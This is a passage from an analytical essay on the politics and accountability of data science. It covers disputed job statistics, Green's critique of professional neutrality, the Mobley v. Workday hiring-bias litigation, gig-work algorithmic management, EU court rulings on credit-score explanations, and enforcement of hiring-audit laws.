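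A more recent dispute in the United States is a harder test of Rinesi's standard. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump called the numbers rigged, without offering evidence, and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The bureau routinely revises its first estimates as more employers answer its survey, and these revisions, though unusually large, came from that process.

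Argentina's critics could point to a fault in the measurement and produce a better number. Trump did neither, though both sides in such a dispute can say that they are defending honest statistics. Revising a figure when better data arrive is also what Rinesi means by adapting to the difficulties of measurement. Nobody showed that anyone had falsified American job figures before or after the dismissal, so the American case differs from Argentina's. But a commissioner who can lose the post over a bad month has a reason to fear the next one, and even accurate figures are less useful to voters who suspect that the commissioner acted on that fear.

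### Who decides what to count?

Ben Green, a data scientist at Harvard, thought that appealing to professional standards did not go nearly far enough. In *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), he argues that data scientists should adopt an explicit politics of social justice, which need not involve supporting a party. In his view, anyone who builds software to decide where the police go or who gets a job is helping to distribute power, and should judge the work by its effects on people's lives. Trying to stay neutral, he says, amounts to supporting existing arrangements.

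Green accepts that police records are biased but thinks the problem starts earlier, with what counts as crime. He cites research finding that employers take more by withholding wages they legally owe than burglars and all other thieves take. Yet the police seldom enforce the law against wage theft, so it hardly features in arguments about predictive policing. A department could apply the repair from the Oakland simulations perfectly and still send every patrol to look for drugs.

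Green makes a similar point about bail. Courts that use a tool to predict which defendants will miss court take it for granted that some of them should be in jail before trial, and use the tool only to decide which ones. Green would rather end cash bail and pretrial detention, and worries that a better algorithm makes the existing system look legitimate and so harder to abolish. In a later version of the paper, he notes that the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted such tools, turned against them in February 2020. Still, jailing 41.9% fewer people would be a very large reform, and we would need separate evidence about its political effects to know whether it would delay abolition or bring it closer.

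Green also objects more bluntly to essays like Rinesi's, which ask a profession to behave well, because ethics codes seldom come with means of enforcement. In one small experiment he cites, showing software engineers their professional association's code had no effect on their behaviour. Rinesi tells data scientists to "consistently refuse to do it wrong", but doesn't say what happens to those who refuse, or who replaces them.

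A government cannot decide what to measure on technical grounds alone, even when measuring inflation. If food prices rise by 30% and all other prices by 10%, a family that spends half its income on food faces inflation of 20%, while one that spends a fifth on food faces 14%. Both figures are correct, but someone has to decide whose shopping goes into the index used to set pensions.

The best reply on Rinesi's behalf is that he only needs a standard of soundness to rule out false answers. The choice of questions can be left to politics, and people on every side of a political argument need sound answers. Green's complaint that the police ignore wage theft depends on an estimate of how much employers steal. If the researchers had inflated that estimate in a good cause, his argument would be much weaker. He is also wary of giving experts more power, and says that unelected technicians should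 not make core decisions about government out of public view. This applies to data scientists committed to social justice as much as to any others.

Rinesi partly answers the question of what to count by demanding the "availability" of statistics as well as their soundness. A government that stops publishing its poverty rate fails that standard. The standard helps much less with figures that no government has ever collected, where there is no old series to defend and no official to dismiss.

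## Who gains and who answers when companies automate decisions about jobs and credit?

In his 2017 essays, Rinesi treats employers and lenders mainly as instruments of the state, which can penalise someone by reporting them to their boss or lowering their credit score. In the January essay, he also says data scientists must help manage the effects of "technology-driven mass unemployment". He wrote only briefly about how companies treat the people they hire or lend to, so the court cases below test his claims and are not his own examples.

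His closest discussion is an essay about an airline, which is less critical of software than the others. On 9 April 2017, security officers dragged a passenger, David Dao, off a United Airlines plane in Chicago because the airline wanted seats for its own staff. Eight days later, in *The Artificial Devil's advocate*, Rinesi (2017) told readers not to blame algorithms. He argues that organisations exist to make people behave in uniform and predictable ways, and that employees near the bottom, whom customers usually meet, have the least freedom to depart from bad rules such as United's.

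Rinesi thinks software could improve on such rules because it can take more of a situation into account than any rule book. It doesn't matter to him whether software would make better ethical choices than the staff, since the staff can't override the rules. He suggests companies make their software predict how the public will react to each decision. A ride-hailing company's software, for example, would then not cancel a pregnant woman's trip to the hospital to pick up a more profitable passenger.

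To take invented figures, suppose an airline can pay a volunteer $2,000 to give up a seat, or remove a passenger for $800 and take a 1% chance that a video of the scene will cost it $5 million. Removal has an expected cost of $50,800, so the software chooses to pay the volunteer. But nobody films the rejection of a job application, and if the chance of a scandal is one in a million, it adds only $5 to the expected cost. The software then chooses the option that would be cheaper if there were no risk of scandal.

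Public embarrassment therefore does little for people seeking jobs or loans, who need another way to make a company answer for its decisions. An applicant may benefit from software that nobody can explain, so who gains from a decision is a separate question from who can see how the company made it and who must answer for it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023.

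American discrimination law mostly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer. But in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She thought that treating software differently from a human decision-maker could gut the law. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful, even if the harm is unintentional, when it hurts a protected group without sufficient justification.

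The latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, went mostly against Workday. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply even when Workday screens people outside the state for jobs elsewhere, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software rejects disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

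Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at job qualifications, not at race, age or disability. That doesn't fully answer the claim about proxies. An employer may treat two years without a job as relevant to an applicant's qualifications, but the applicant may have spent them in hospital. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the other proposed classes could include millions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions". It points out that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure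 them.

This affects how much power Workday has. Suppose ten employers each have an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 11% (0.8^10). If they all follow the same score, it is 80%. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a shared fault could shut someone out of a large part of the job market. But if customers really configure it in very different ways, Workday has less power over any one applicant, and applicants have less in common on which to base a group lawsuit.

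Applicants' lack of information makes suing even harder. To join the group bringing the age-discrimination claim, they must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it scored them. The companies have the records that would settle this. Claims Journal reports that experts think there are few lawsuits partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI.

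A vendor can say that the employer made the decision, and the employer can respond that it trusted the vendor. Lin's agency ruling makes the vendor's excuse harder to use. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut employers have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Mills gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on whether to break up the age group.

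### Working for an app

Companies also use software to assign tasks, set pay, and monitor and discipline workers. Researchers call this algorithmic management, and it is most visible in taxi and delivery apps. The Irish Times (2023) reported an estimated 28 million platform workers in the EU. They are formally self-employed and lack employees' rights, but software governs their work.

These apps are closer to Rinesi's small, fast rewards than anything in China's social credit system. An app can offer or withhold the next job seconds after a courier does something, without any official being involved. *Working with Algorithms?*, by Dedema and Rosenbaum, discusses how an app can also control which clients a worker reaches and what the worker knows about them. The company gains detailed supervision without paying many supervisors.

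Workers can gain too. The Irish Times described research in which some of the Dublin couriers interviewed preferred an algorithm as a boss, though the research also found exploitation. The evidence from hiring is stronger. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

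The AI drew out more job-relevant information, which helped the company and many of the applicants. But human recruiters still read the results and decided whom to hire, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that rejects people by itself.

A worker who benefits from software may still be in its owner's power. Wright (2022), in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*, summarises an argument by the political theorists James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad that algorithms help bosses dominate workers. They draw on the republican tradition in philosophy, in which a master dominates a servant by being able to interfere at will, even if he is kind and never does. On this view, a well-paid courier is still dominated if the company can change the pay formula overnight without having to give anyone a reason.

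Human bosses could do this long before apps, as Rinesi's airline essay would suggest, and a courier who dislikes one app can sometimes switch to another. Software mostly adds reach, and often leaves people with no one to complain to. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, conducted for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 40% in Japan. Managers often said the tools improved their decisions, but some also complained that accountability was unclear and that they couldn't easily follow the tools' logic.

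The EU's Platform Work Directive is aimed at this problem. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and it lets workers demand an explanation and a review. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. The requirement for a human decision matters only if that person actually considers the case. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's removal of several drivers had been little more than symbolic.

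### What can a refused borrower find out?

People often know roughly which of their activities produce the data behind their credit scores, and they learn the result. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) pointed out that the opaque step is how the data is turned into a score. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have given borrowers a way to ask about that step.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids companies from making decisions about a person solely by automated means when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

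SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued that this rule did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. Workday now makes a similar argument about employers. In SCHUFA's case, a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA refused to tell the applicant how it had weighted the data because it considered the weighting a trade secret.

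The court rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the law, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not have made a decision. The court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not itself rule the scoring unlawful.

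The second judgment, in February 2025, settled what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear, concise account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be.

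In the earlier example, the borrower's score was 12% and the lender's limit was 10%. A useful answer might be that one fewer missed payment would have lowered the score to 9%. The agency can find this out by rerunning the model with one number changed, even if the model is too complicated for anyone to understand fully. The right therefore helps borrowers when a model is complex as well as when it is secret. If the agency claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides what the borrower can see.

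A refused applicant in the EU can therefore ask which personal data the company used and how those data led to the result. If the decision was automated in the court's sense, and the company relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can also have a person review it. None of this gives the applicant a right to the loan. The court's wording also leaves room for dispute about how heavily a lender may rely on a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

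The EU's AI Act would add duties that apply even if an applicant asks no questions. It classes most software for hiring, managing workers and assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Suppliers must test such systems and control the quality of their data, and the companies using them must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay does not affect the two credit judgments, so until December 2027 borrowers' rights to ask about a decision will be stronger than their protection against a badly built system.

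### Do explanations and audits change who is in control?

Andrew Balch, a critic of such reforms, argues that making software fairer and more transparent does not change who controls it. The loan example shows why this objection is serious. The lender chose the data, the goal and the 10% limit. Even if an auditor found the model equally accurate for men and women, and the borrower got an excellent explanation, the lender would still have made those choices and would still refuse the same people.

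But laws can take some of those choices away. According to an LSE blog post, people can demand to know what data went into a credit score and insist on keeping health data out, however complex the score is. A regulator can enforce both requirements without understanding the model.

Liability can also change how much default risk the lender accepts. The lender in the example approved a loan only if its expected profit, 1,000 − 10,000p, was above zero, where p is the probability of default. Suppose each refusal now costs it an average of $300 in reviews and compensation. It then does better to approve whenever 1,000 − 10,000p is above −300, that is, when p is below 13%, so the borrower at 12% gets the loan. The lender still owns the model, but it has to count some of the harm it used to ignore. It may also raise its prices, and more of its borrowers will default.

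Balch's objection is more convincing against rules that nobody enforces. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Mills reports fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation. Yet *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of 391 employers, found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors looking at the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

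Going back to human decisions would not solve opacity, because a recruiter who dislikes an applicant's name may not admit it, or even know it. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a reply than those with distinctively white names. No single applicant could have detected a difference that small. Some of the companies may have used screening software, so the study does not measure human bias alone, but it shows that outsiders can test a hiring process without seeing inside it. Testing software is easier, because an auditor with access can submit the same application twice and change only the name.

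Explanations, audits and liability all leave the company to decide whether to use the software. German employment law gives employees some say in that decision. An elected works council can block technology for monitoring employees until it reaches an agreement with the employer or an arbitration board settles the matter. Rejected applicants for jobs and credit have no such council, and most of them will never learn who the others are.
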